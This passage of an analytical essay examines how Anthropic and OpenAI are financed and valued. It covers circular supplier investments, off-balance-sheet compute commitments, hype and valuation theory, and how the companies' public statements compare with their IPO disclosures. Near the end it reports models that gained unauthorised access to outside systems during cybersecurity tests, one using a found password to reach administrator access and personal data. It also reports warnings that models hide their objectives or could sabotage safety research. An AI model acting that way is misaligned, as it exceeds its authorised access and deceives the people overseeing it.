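After the second step, the cloud company has spent 60 cents and holds shares it values at $1. In effect it has swapped computing for equity, which may be a very good trade. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses 60 cents overall, but it reports a 40-cent profit first and a $1 loss later, perhaps by years. So the loop can make a supplier's results look better for a while, even if every entry in its books is correct.

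Investors can record very large gains on their shares without receiving any cash. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which one investor raised the value of its Anthropic stock by about $50.5 billion in one quarter because later investors had paid a higher price for shares.

### Terms of the main deals

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI set the pattern. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, reportedly providing much of it as credits for its own cloud, Azure. In return, it became OpenAI's only cloud provider and received 20% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI then needed more computing capacity than Azure could provide. In January 2025, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity in place of exclusivity. It gave up that right in October, in a restructuring that left it with about 27% of OpenAI and in which OpenAI promised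 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models ceased to be exclusive. Some of Microsoft's rights had also depended on whether OpenAI reached AGI. By then Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. It had said that January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of signed business.

Anthropic has similar arrangements with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum it must pay each one. The table compares those sums with what the same companies promised to invest between November 2025 and April 2026.

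| Supplier | Promised investment | Minimum payments from Anthropic | Investment as a portion of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | up to $40bn | $121.3bn | 33% |
| Amazon | up to $25bn | $110.0bn | 23% |
| Microsoft | up to $5bn | $44.9bn | 11% |
| Together | up to $70bn | $276.2bn | 25% |

Even if Anthropic spent all of its suppliers' investment on their services, it would have to find three quarters of the bill elsewhere. Including the $26 billion in shares that strategic partners bought at the IPO would raise the suppliers' portion to about 35%. The money also comes with conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of its investment to revenue targets, and Amazon's later instalments depend on capacity milestones, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contracts.

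The chip designer Broadcom goes further and finances the rent on its own equipment. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of the quarterly fees on leased chips. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, but they let it use the chips before paying for them. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. The delay is expensive, since at 9%, $1 billion of postponed rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

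Nvidia's first plan to invest in OpenAI came closest to a supplier funding purchases of its own products. In September 2025 the two companies signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That came to about $10 billion a gigawatt, roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt data centre costs to build. The letter never became a binding contract for that sum. Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, and its investment was no longer tied to the installation of its chips.

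AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, gives equity to its customer. Under an agreement from October 2025, OpenAI plans to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it reaches milestones. The last shares become available only if AMD's stock reaches $600, which would make all 160 million worth $96 billion. The deal works as a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for through dilution. AMD's stock rose by almost a quarter on the day of the announcement, which suggests that shareholders did not initially object.

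Outsiders can check these arrangements only in part. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 ties, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai, a cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

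### When the loop hides weak demand

Manufacturers such as carmakers have long lent customers the money to buy their products. This practice, known as vendor finance, works as long as the buyer can pay from its own income. It went badly wrong in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young network company that bought its equipment. Lucent's sales looked healthy until Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, because Lucent's loans had funded purchases that Winstar had too few subscribers to pay for.

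For an AI developer, the test is how much of its computing bill its customers could pay. Anthropic would have failed it in the first half of 2025, when it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A year later those costs had fallen to 55% of revenue, or about 74% on the broader figures that Kahn reports. On either measure, customers now pay enough to cover these bills. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covered just under half of its adjusted costs, and investors had to cover the rest.

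If a supplier could rent its chips to another customer for as much money, its investment in an AI company is not what keeps those chips in use. In early 2026, when rents were rising, most suppliers probably could have done so. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because many of the other potential customers were AI companies that also depended on investors' money. If investors lost interest in all of them at once, rents would fall just as the suppliers' stakes in AI companies lost value.

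Circular financing seems to have sped up Anthropic's growth without creating the demand for its products. OpenAI also has real demand, with 1.2 billion weekly users by its own count, but at current prices the revenue from that demand doesn't cover the cost of its computing capacity.

### Who builds and who borrows

OpenAI spent $46 million on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, less than the software company Salesforce spent. It had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It also had about $665 billion of off-balance-sheet purchase commitments, mostly for compute.

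This is possible because other companies build the data centres. For a site that costs $38 billion, a partner might put in $8 billion of its own and borrow the other $30 billion. Lenders will provide the money because an AI developer has signed a contract to pay for the capacity over many years. The partner records the building, the chips and the debt, while the developer records a cost each time a payment falls due. American accounting rules generally require a tenant to record a liability once it gains control of a particular building or set of machines, but not for capacity it has only promised to buy. Those promises go in the notes to the accounts.

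OpenAI has a good reason to let its partners do the borrowing. It has no official credit rating, which makes cheap loans hard to get, as Kitson explains. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have ratings and long borrowing histories, so they are better able to carry the debt, and they charge a margin for doing so. This transfers only part of the risk, because a partner can repay its lenders comfortably only if OpenAI keeps paying.

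Dina calls OpenAI's obligations real, while critics cited by Kitson doubt the reliability of what they call non-binding commitments. Dina and the critics may be referring to different contracts. If the commitments are binding, OpenAI owes far more than its balance sheet suggests. If they aren't, its suppliers' orders are less certain than they appear, and so is the security for some of the suppliers' loans.

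Anthropic uses similar methods. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, published before the company's S-1 became public, cited reports of a chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic's lease on SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre runs until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts the contract's full value at up to $45 billion. Because of the exit terms, however, neither side can count on more than 90 days' rent at any time, or about $3.75 billion.

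The clause protects Anthropic if demand falls or cheaper capacity arrives. It also allows SpaceX, a direct competitor, to take away a large block of computing power within three months, perhaps to use for its own models. SpaceX would then lose Anthropic's rent, which at the full rate would equal about half of its AI segment's third-quarter revenue. It had also just sold shares to the public partly on the strength of that segment. Because each company can hurt the other, a sudden exit is less likely while chips stay scarce.

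### What investors get for their money

Strategic investors have few votes. Anthropic says in its S-1 that its non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to strategic business partners. The shares generally become voting stock only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon's contract caps its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's board. It took an observer seat in late 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership.

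The cloud companies' power over AI developers comes from commercial terms. Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's sales even before OpenAI had any profit to share, and exclusivity kept OpenAI's business away from other clouds. Google set revenue targets that reward Anthropic for growing quickly. Suppliers also influence which chips developers write their software for, and switching chips takes time. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. PitchBook (2026) warns that if Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic could lose both revenue and investment.

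Anthropic has limited this power by using several suppliers. It runs its models on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's, which InterCapital considers a genuine choice of supply. OpenAI did the same when it added Oracle and Amazon as suppliers alongside Microsoft. But few companies can supply capacity on this scale, and most of them are already shareholders.

Financial investors have simpler leverage because they can stay out of the next round. SoftBank's drop from $30 billion in March to a few hundred million dollars in November lowered OpenAI's price more than any board seat could have.

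### How much Anthropic still needs investors

Anthropic's cash is the best evidence against the idea that frontier developers depend on each new funding round to keep operating. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised in five years. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was larger than the amount Anthropic had used up. PitchBook had earlier said that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion in capital, but the filing suggests that most of it was unspent.

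The figure should be interpreted carefully because $95 billion of the money arrived in the two rounds of 2026, leaving Anthropic little time to spend it. The company's positive cash flow in the first half of the year is stronger evidence, because it shows customers were paying for current operations. The IPO and the partners' share purchase then brought in about $105 billion more. Together with the $131 billion left from earlier rounds, that is over three times what its compute contracts require in the year after September 2026, although its total commitments are several times larger again.

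Anthropic could therefore go without new investors for a while, so it has less immediate need to impress them than critics of the industry assume. It did need investors' money to get its contracts, since few suppliers would commit $100 billion of capacity to a customer with no cash reserves. OpenAI needs new money more urgently, because even if the $20 billion round closes in full, it will cover less than six months of losses at the third-quarter rate.

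## How a promise of transformative AI raises a company's valuation

Investors who buy shares in Anthropic or OpenAI are paying partly for the business that exists now and partly for the chance of a far larger one. A simple formula separates the two:

price = p × (value if transformative) + (1 − p) × (ordinary value)

In this formula, p is the probability that the company builds transformative AI and that its shareholders profit from it. Both values are discounted to the present, so they shrink the longer investors must wait for the profits.

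Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic would be worth $10 trillion if it succeeded and $300 billion as an ordinary, prosperous software company. Its May 2026 funding round valued it at $965 billion, which would imply that investors put the probability of success, p, at (965 − 300) ÷ (10,000 − 300), or about 6.9%. Each additional percentage point would have added $97 billion to the valuation, about one and a half times what Anthropic raised in that round.

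A p of 6.9% is compatible with a strong belief in transformative AI. Investors might have seen a 40% chance that it would arrive soon enough to matter, a 35% chance that Anthropic would be the one to build it, and a 49% chance that shareholders would keep the profits instead of losing them to competitors, customers or governments. Those chances multiply to 6.9%.

### Why large and distant claims pay

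Doubling the prize to $20 trillion would add almost $690 billion to Anthropic's valuation if p stayed the same, whereas doubling the value of the ordinary business would add about $280 billion. Investors may well think a bigger prize is less likely, but they have no good way to work out how much less. They also have no test today that could show whether the chance p is 3% or 7%, a difference worth $388 billion. Exaggerating a forecast of next quarter's sales is much riskier, because the company will have to publish the actual figure within months.

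The further away a promised date is, the harder the claim is to disprove, but the less it adds to a company's valuation. At a discount rate of 10% a year, about $26 trillion in ten years is worth $10 trillion today. If investors expected the same sum in fifteen years instead, its present value would drop to $6.2 trillion and Anthropic's valuation to about $705 billion. The most profitable date to promise is therefore soon enough that the payoff is still worth a lot after discounting, but too late for anyone to check before the next funding round.

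Such claims suit venture funds because a fund can succeed even if most of its investments fail. The venture firm Bessemer warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money on Anthropic, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). At the IPO price, Bessemer's stake was worth about $10 billion, and Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed had stakes worth about $25 billion each. Menlo was among the firms set to make more than ten times their money.

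Private markets also give more weight to optimistic investors. An investor who thinks p is 2% cannot easily bet against a private company, only stay out, so investors who think p is higher set the price in a funding round. Fortune (2026) described demand for Anthropic's May round as "relentless" and linked it to the fear of missing out. Now that Anthropic is listed, doubters can also push the price down by selling borrowed shares.

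### Theories of expectation and hype

The sociologist Jens Beckert argued in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that nobody can calculate a number like p when the future is truly open. People who must invest anyway rely on what Beckert calls fictional expectations, imagined futures that they treat as if they were going to happen. Some of these futures do arrive, so "fictional" doesn't mean false. Beckert's general theory of capitalism, which draws on history and economic sociology, explains why people can use a persuasive story in place of an estimate.

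Harro van Lente, who studies innovation, has described since the 1990s how such promises turn into obligations once people accept them. If engineers, funders and rival firms all agree that a technology is coming, each has to work on it or explain why not. Van Lente drew this from case studies of earlier technologies, but it fits frontier AI developers well. A promise of AGI helps a company raise money and sign contracts for chips, and the company then needs something close to AGI to pay for the chips.

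Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, builds on both. The paper distinguishes ordinary hype, a short burst of excitement that usually ends in disappointment, from "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because the promise has no date, it is almost impossible to check, and investment keeps coming. Deep hype draws on several uncertainties, including what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it would be worth. A company can also revise a vague promise after a setback that would have proved a narrower one wrong. The argument is based on statements and documents from AGI's promoters, but it fits less well where they give a date that people can check. Amodei, for example, has claimed that AI would surpass human capabilities by 2026 or 2027, according to American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM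 Bubble*.

Merchant argues more specifically that the promise of AGI served OpenAI in place of a business model. It attracted investors, helped sell software to companies, and drew researchers who could have earned more elsewhere. Merchant finds a precedent in John McCarthy, who said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when "we were trying to get money for a summer study." Merchant's sources, which are public interviews, the founders' emails and press coverage, show that OpenAI made the promise and raised money, but not how much it would have raised without the promise.

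Critics can spread the same claims. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's account of what its product can do but calls the result frightening. For example, a critic who warns that a chatbot will soon put every lawyer out of work is repeating the company's claim that the chatbot can do a lawyer's job.

### Measuring what a claim does to a price

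These five writers mostly interpret what people have said and written, and don't measure how much a claim adds to a valuation. An event study can measure this by comparing a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement expected from the market as a whole. In a famous 2001 event study, the finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau examined companies that had taken internet-style names during the dot-com boom. The shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the company did much business online. That is a very large effect for a name change, though it comes from a period of unusual excitement.

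OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to study because private companies have no daily share price. Evidence from listed companies is suggestive at best. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, a presentation by the NYU Stern finance professor Aswath Damodaran, gives one example. Alphabet lost 5.4% of its market value, or more than $100 billion, when Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left in 2026 to found a start-up. Investors evidently put a high value on people who might build better AI, but they could just as easily have been thinking of next year's cloud sales as of AGI.

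Researchers can now watch Anthropic's share price every day, but they will have to separate the effect of its claims from many other influences on the price. The Nasdaq index fell 10% in the week Anthropic listed, and on that Friday Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% to $88.91. Shares can fall this much even if nothing about AI changes, because raising the discount rate from 10% to 11% cuts the present value of a payoff ten years away by about 9%.

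### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and listeners cannot verify it. It can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. But a founder who is selling shares wants a high price however likely AGI is, so investors have good reason to discount what the founder says about it.

A company's claim that AI will be transformative is more convincing when the company backs it with an action that would be a bad bet for anyone who didn't believe it. For example, a compute contract might cost $10 billion and bring in $60 billion if AI proves transformative, but only $5 billion if it doesn't. A company that privately puts the chance of transformative AI at 20% expects to get back $16 billion, so it signs. One that puts the chance at 2% expects $6.1 billion, so it doesn't sign. Investors can therefore infer something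 about a company's beliefs from a signed contract that they couldn't infer from a speech.

The signal is weaker when signing itself benefits the company. If news of the contract impressed investors enough to save existing shareholders $5 billion in dilution, the doubting company would expect to gain $11.1 billion and would sign too. This objection partly applies to Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments, since its suppliers and newer shareholders would bear much of the loss if demand fell short. The commitments are still hard to explain unless its managers expect enormous growth, but they don't show that the managers expect AGI, because a company could need that much compute just to serve customers with better versions of today's models.

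When insiders keep their shares, that is also some evidence of their confidence in the company. Anthropic's existing shareholders sold very little in its IPO, but Dina reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock. Those sales are weak evidence of doubt, because people with most of their wealth in one company have sensible reasons to sell some of it.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product could endanger humanity also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Merchant thinks the danger made OpenAI's work seem momentous, and that its promise to develop AI safely made it look better than Google, whose products already had a reputation for being creepy. Damodaran also sees a commercial motive. AI companies compete to seem trustworthy because business customers give them access to secrets. He suspects that Amodei and Altman protest too much when they talk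 about protecting the world.

But a warning can also lower the price. Suppose it persuades investors to raise p from 6.9% to 7.9%, which alone would add $97 billion. Suppose it also persuades them that governments might take control of such a dangerous technology, leaving shareholders with only the ordinary $300 billion. If investors think this would happen in more than about one in eight of the cases where the company succeeds, the warning lowers the price overall. At one in five, Anthropic's price would fall to about $910 billion. Customers may also react badly, since a bank has little reason to give its files to a system that its maker calls dangerous.

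Anthropic's behaviour when it sold shares to the public fits this second account better. Mowshowitz found that its S-1 plays down the danger "quite a lot", and also plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had thought that fear raised its valuation, it would have had reason to emphasise the danger there. Dina reports that at least one analyst took the warnings literally and listed the end of humanity among the risks of owning the stock.

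### Does revenue explain the price?

The main alternative explanation is that investors are paying for sales growth, and that talk of AGI adds little to valuations. One test is to compare valuations with the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The run rates in the table come mainly from Wang's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* and INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch*. The November 2026 figure is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

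| | Valuation | Latest run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5bn | $1bn (December 2024) | 62 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380bn | $9bn (end of 2025) | 42 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn (May 2026) | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1,500bn | $68bn (third quarter) | 22 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852bn | $25bn (February 2026) | 34 |
| OpenAI, December 2026 (sought) | $1,250bn | $50bn (autumn 2026) | 25 |

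Anthropic's valuation rose 24-fold between March 2025 and its IPO, while its revenue run rate rose 68-fold. If growing belief in AGI had driven the price, investors should have paid more for each dollar of revenue, but they paid much less. The first two valuation-to-revenue multiples are somewhat too high because revenue had grown by the time each round closed, but correcting for that would not remove the decline. OpenAI's multiple would also be lower, at about 18, if OpenAI counted sales through partners the way Anthropic does.

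Bankers also valued Anthropic from its revenue. They applied a multiple to the $190–200 billion the company expects in 2028, Wang reports, although looking two years ahead is unusual. Using 2028 revenue makes the company look much less expensive. ION Analytics calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would be 200 times Anthropic's 2025 revenue but only 10 times its 2028 forecast. At the actual IPO price, the valuation is just under 8 times the 2028 forecast. In August, Palantir and Cloudflare, software companies that are not trying to build superintelligence, traded at 53 and about 42 times their expected 2026 revenue.

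Slower growth also coincided with a lower valuation. Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), but listed at $1.5 trillion after its growth slowed in the third quarter. Its mission had not changed. The wider market was falling too, so slower growth may account for only part of the shortfall.

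Revenue growth explains most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation since early 2025, but not why investors will pay 22 times the run rate. They must expect far more growth. In *Anthropic*, a June analysis for PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated that the company would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify a $965 billion valuation. Damodaran assumes that Anthropic will keep 30% of its revenue as after-tax profit and that investors require a 10% return. On those assumptions, a $2 trillion valuation requires about $1.2 trillion of annual revenue if the market takes ten years to mature, or close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. The IPO valuation would then require about $900 billion in ten years, 13 times the current run rate. Sales on that scale again presuppose that AI does much of the work people do now, so a valuation based on forecast revenue still depends on a milder version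 of the promise of transformative AI.

The formula cannot show whether p rose between May and November either, because nobody can observe what Anthropic's ordinary business was worth. If it was still worth $300 billion in November, the IPO price implies that p had risen to 12.4%. If it had grown to $900 billion, p was 6.6%, slightly lower than in May.

### A market of $30 trillion

Companies often justify such forecasts with a total addressable market, which is the annual revenue they would have if they won every possible sale. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market exceeds $30 trillion. This reportedly covers all the work AI models could do, rather than what businesses now spend on software (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). The figure is nearly as large as US annual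 output and about a quarter of the world's.

Revenue of $900 billion would be only 3% of a $30 trillion market. But if that market estimate is based on what people now earn for the work, it probably overstates what an AI company could charge. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the market would shrink to $3 trillion and Anthropic would need 30% of it, though customers would presumably buy more at the lower price. Customers could also turn to specialised models built on cheap open ones, which Alex Brunicki, a venture investor quoted by Nolan, expects to threaten Anthropic's share.

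Brunicki thinks professional investors will treat the number as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts, while small investors are more likely to take it at face value. Damodaran calls market-size estimates a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers. These estimates do not always work. SpaceX claimed a $28.5 trillion market before its listing, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, the claim has not supported its share price.

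### The case for a bubble and against it

In a bubble, people pay more for a company than its likely profits justify, usually because they expect to sell at a higher price. An essay in American Affairs argues that this happened with OpenAI, whose valuation rose from $80 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in September 2025 while it was making heavy losses. According to the essay, the price made sense only if superintelligence arrived by about 2028, and language models could not achieve superintelligence because they merely match statistical patterns. The essay says investors were following the example of Uber, which lost $33 billion over its first fourteen years but still had a huge IPO because it told a good story.

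Anthropic's growth has weakened the essay's claim that AI could automate only relatively low-value work and that users would not pay enough for it. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing power, up from 68 cents a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, according to Sacra, although the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. The essay's point about investors' incentives is stronger, because Menlo can sell its shares for ten times what it paid whether or not Anthropic ever earns $900 billion a year.

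A comparison with the dot-com boom partly supports both sides. In October 1999, Nolan writes, 199 internet stocks had a combined value of $450 billion and sales of $21 billion, a ratio of about 21. Anthropic's multiple in November 2026 was almost the same, but it was based on a run rate, while the 1999 figure appears to use actual sales. Anthropic's actual revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion, so it listed at more than 42 times sales, twice the dot-com ratio. However, the internet companies were losing 30 cents for every dollar of sales, while Anthropic's operating loss in its latest quarter was about 3 cents per dollar.

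Anthropic could be worth its price even if AI companies as a group are overpriced. Damodaran conservatively puts the combined value of AI product and service businesses at $5 trillion. To support that value at a 20% margin, they would need about $5 trillion of annual revenue within ten years. All listed American technology companies together earned $2.4 trillion last year, according to The Next Web. Brunicki expects the winners to be larger than any previous companies, but he also expects many of the start-ups now raising money at multi-billion-dollar valuations to "go to zero."

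## What the companies tell the public and what they tell investors

Valuations depend on what people believe about AI, and many of those beliefs come from the companies. An executive can describe the same technology in an essay, a private pitch and a prospectus, but the penalty for being wrong differs in each. Comparing the three helps show which claims a company will stand behind when that penalty is high.

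### How the penalties differ

Someone who makes a mistaken claim in an essay or interview risks little except their reputation, at least while the company is private. Private investors can sue over a false pitch, but under the main American anti-fraud rule they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A prospectus, the part of an S-1 that goes to buyers of the shares, is much riskier for the company. If it contains an important falsehood or omission, buyers can recover losses without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

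Companies list nearly every danger their lawyers can think of, because investors may sue over a risk left out of the prospectus, but nobody sues because a listed danger failed to appear. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that an omitted risk will wipe out an $81 billion share offering and that buyers will sue successfully. Leaving it out has an expected cost of $8.1 million, while adding a sentence of warning costs almost nothing. Risk sections therefore overstate dangers, and one more item on the list is weak evidence of what worries the managers. Disclosures of past incidents are better evidence. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by calling something a possibility when it has already happened, which gives lawyers a reason to disclose actual incidents.

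Sales passages, such as a founders' letter, have the opposite bias from risk sections because their writers want people to buy. The law also restricts them less, since courts tend to dismiss vague praise as salesmanship and generally treat a "we believe" statement as misleading only if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that undercut it. So an admission of danger is more informative in a sales passage than in a risk section.

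### Trillions of dollars, as a trap and as a market

Amodei published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic raised $30 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. The warnings cover bioterrorism, autocracy, lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Amodei wrote that it might be only one or two years before "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next." He included AI companies among the dangers because they control the data centres, the models and a channel to millions of users.

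In the bleakest passage of his essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain. Quartz took this to mean that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down, and remarked that Amodei was speaking from "a podium built out of venture capital." That is a fair description of his position, but the passage also gives readers a reason to distrust and regulate his own company. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

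Anthropic reportedly planned to pitch investors on a $30 trillion market. Amodei has described a trap in which the money to be made from AI makes restraint very hard, and the pitch would present that same money as a reason to buy shares. The two statements are consistent, and if Amodei is right, Anthropic is caught in the trap too.

Two older statements from Anthropic are harder to reconcile. In March 2023, it wrote in "Core Views on AI Safety" that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. A month later, TechCrunch obtained a pitch in which Anthropic told private investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up." A company can keep its methods secret both to avoid speeding up progress and to protect its lead, but Anthropic gave each audience only the reason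 likely to appeal to it.

### Anthropic's S-1 on its mission and its dangers

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its S-1 that it must weigh their interests alongside its public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The founders write in their letter that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

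Anthropic promises as much in the filing as in its public essays. It expects AI to speed up medicine so much that it may cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) contrasts this with the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology." *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a September draft, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic bet that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet had. That is a larger change than the usual definition of transformative AI requires.

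The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It takes up 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX's. Length alone is weak evidence of candour, because the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

Anthropic's S-1 contains an unusual warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with great autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization." Staff had expressed it much more bluntly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in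 September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives," and that a colleague put the odds of extinction at more than 10%.

Anthropic also warns of a danger from its own use of AI. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research." A model with the wrong goals could undermine that research or plant flaws in the training of later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they are safe. In Mowshowitz's reading, using AI to build better AI is also Anthropic's main hope of beating its competitors.

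Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." Shareholders can lose only what they invested. If an incident did $5 trillion of damage and Anthropic could pay out its entire IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, victims and governments would still bear $3.5 trillion. In practice they would bear more, because the company's value would collapse when it had to pay.

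The table compares how Anthropic and Amodei have presented three subjects.

| Subject | To the public | To investors, as a reason to buy | To investors, as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that builds AI | Perhaps one or two years away | Central to the business plan | Could corrupt research and later models |
| The money | "Trillions of dollars per year," which makes restraint hard | A market of more than $30 trillion | Customers can cut back faster than Anthropic can |
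| Catastrophe | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | A danger that Anthropic was founded to help avoid | "Catastrophic or existential risks," without a number |

### Frank disclosure, boilerplate or softening

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid," and its account of past incidents supports this. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It still had an obvious commercial reason to keep quiet about the incidents, though it also had a strong legal reason to disclose them.

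Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist quoted by Ortutay, thinks the warnings are there because American law requires them of any company going public. The wording often fits that view. For example, Anthropic says its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, then adds that this "could adversely affect our business." But fear of lawsuits is an unlikely reason to mention extinction, since no investors would survive to sue. A likelier legal reason is that Amodei had discussed the danger publicly for years, so leaving it out would have looked like concealment. In that case the filing doesn't independently confirm what he writes in his essays, because the essays are part of the reason it includes the warning.

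The State of AI, a news site, argues that the filing matters because existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss until it had to do so under legal liability. This would be a good argument about a sales passage, but a warning in a risk section makes a company less likely to be sued, so Anthropic still risks little by discussing the subject there.

Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down the danger, and he bases this partly on its wording. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats giving AI the right goals as an ordinary engineering problem. The S-1 warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale," which is clearly different in tone from Amodei's warning in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.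 Mowshowitz was writing about the October version, and Rijo reports that Anthropic added new text on AI safety in November.

Dates and probabilities invite lawsuits, so any company's lawyers would be inclined to remove them, and the absence of Amodei's 10–25% is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. What the company emphasises in its sales material is better evidence. In Anthropic's roadshow video for IPO investors, one of the eleven chapters covers both safety and frontier research, while three cover customers, including the insurer AIG.

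Anthropic has also described its willingness to slow down in different ways. *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in June the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development if other developers agreed and someone could enforce it. Mowshowitz found the same condition in the S-1. Apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But when the shares began trading, Amodei promised "unequivocally" to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). He may only have meant that Anthropic would finish its own safety checks, whatever its competitors did, but many listeners would have heard a much bigger promise. Anthropic's public shareholders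 can now sue over misleading speeches and essays as well as filings, so Amodei may become more careful in public too.

### Risks to people who own no shares

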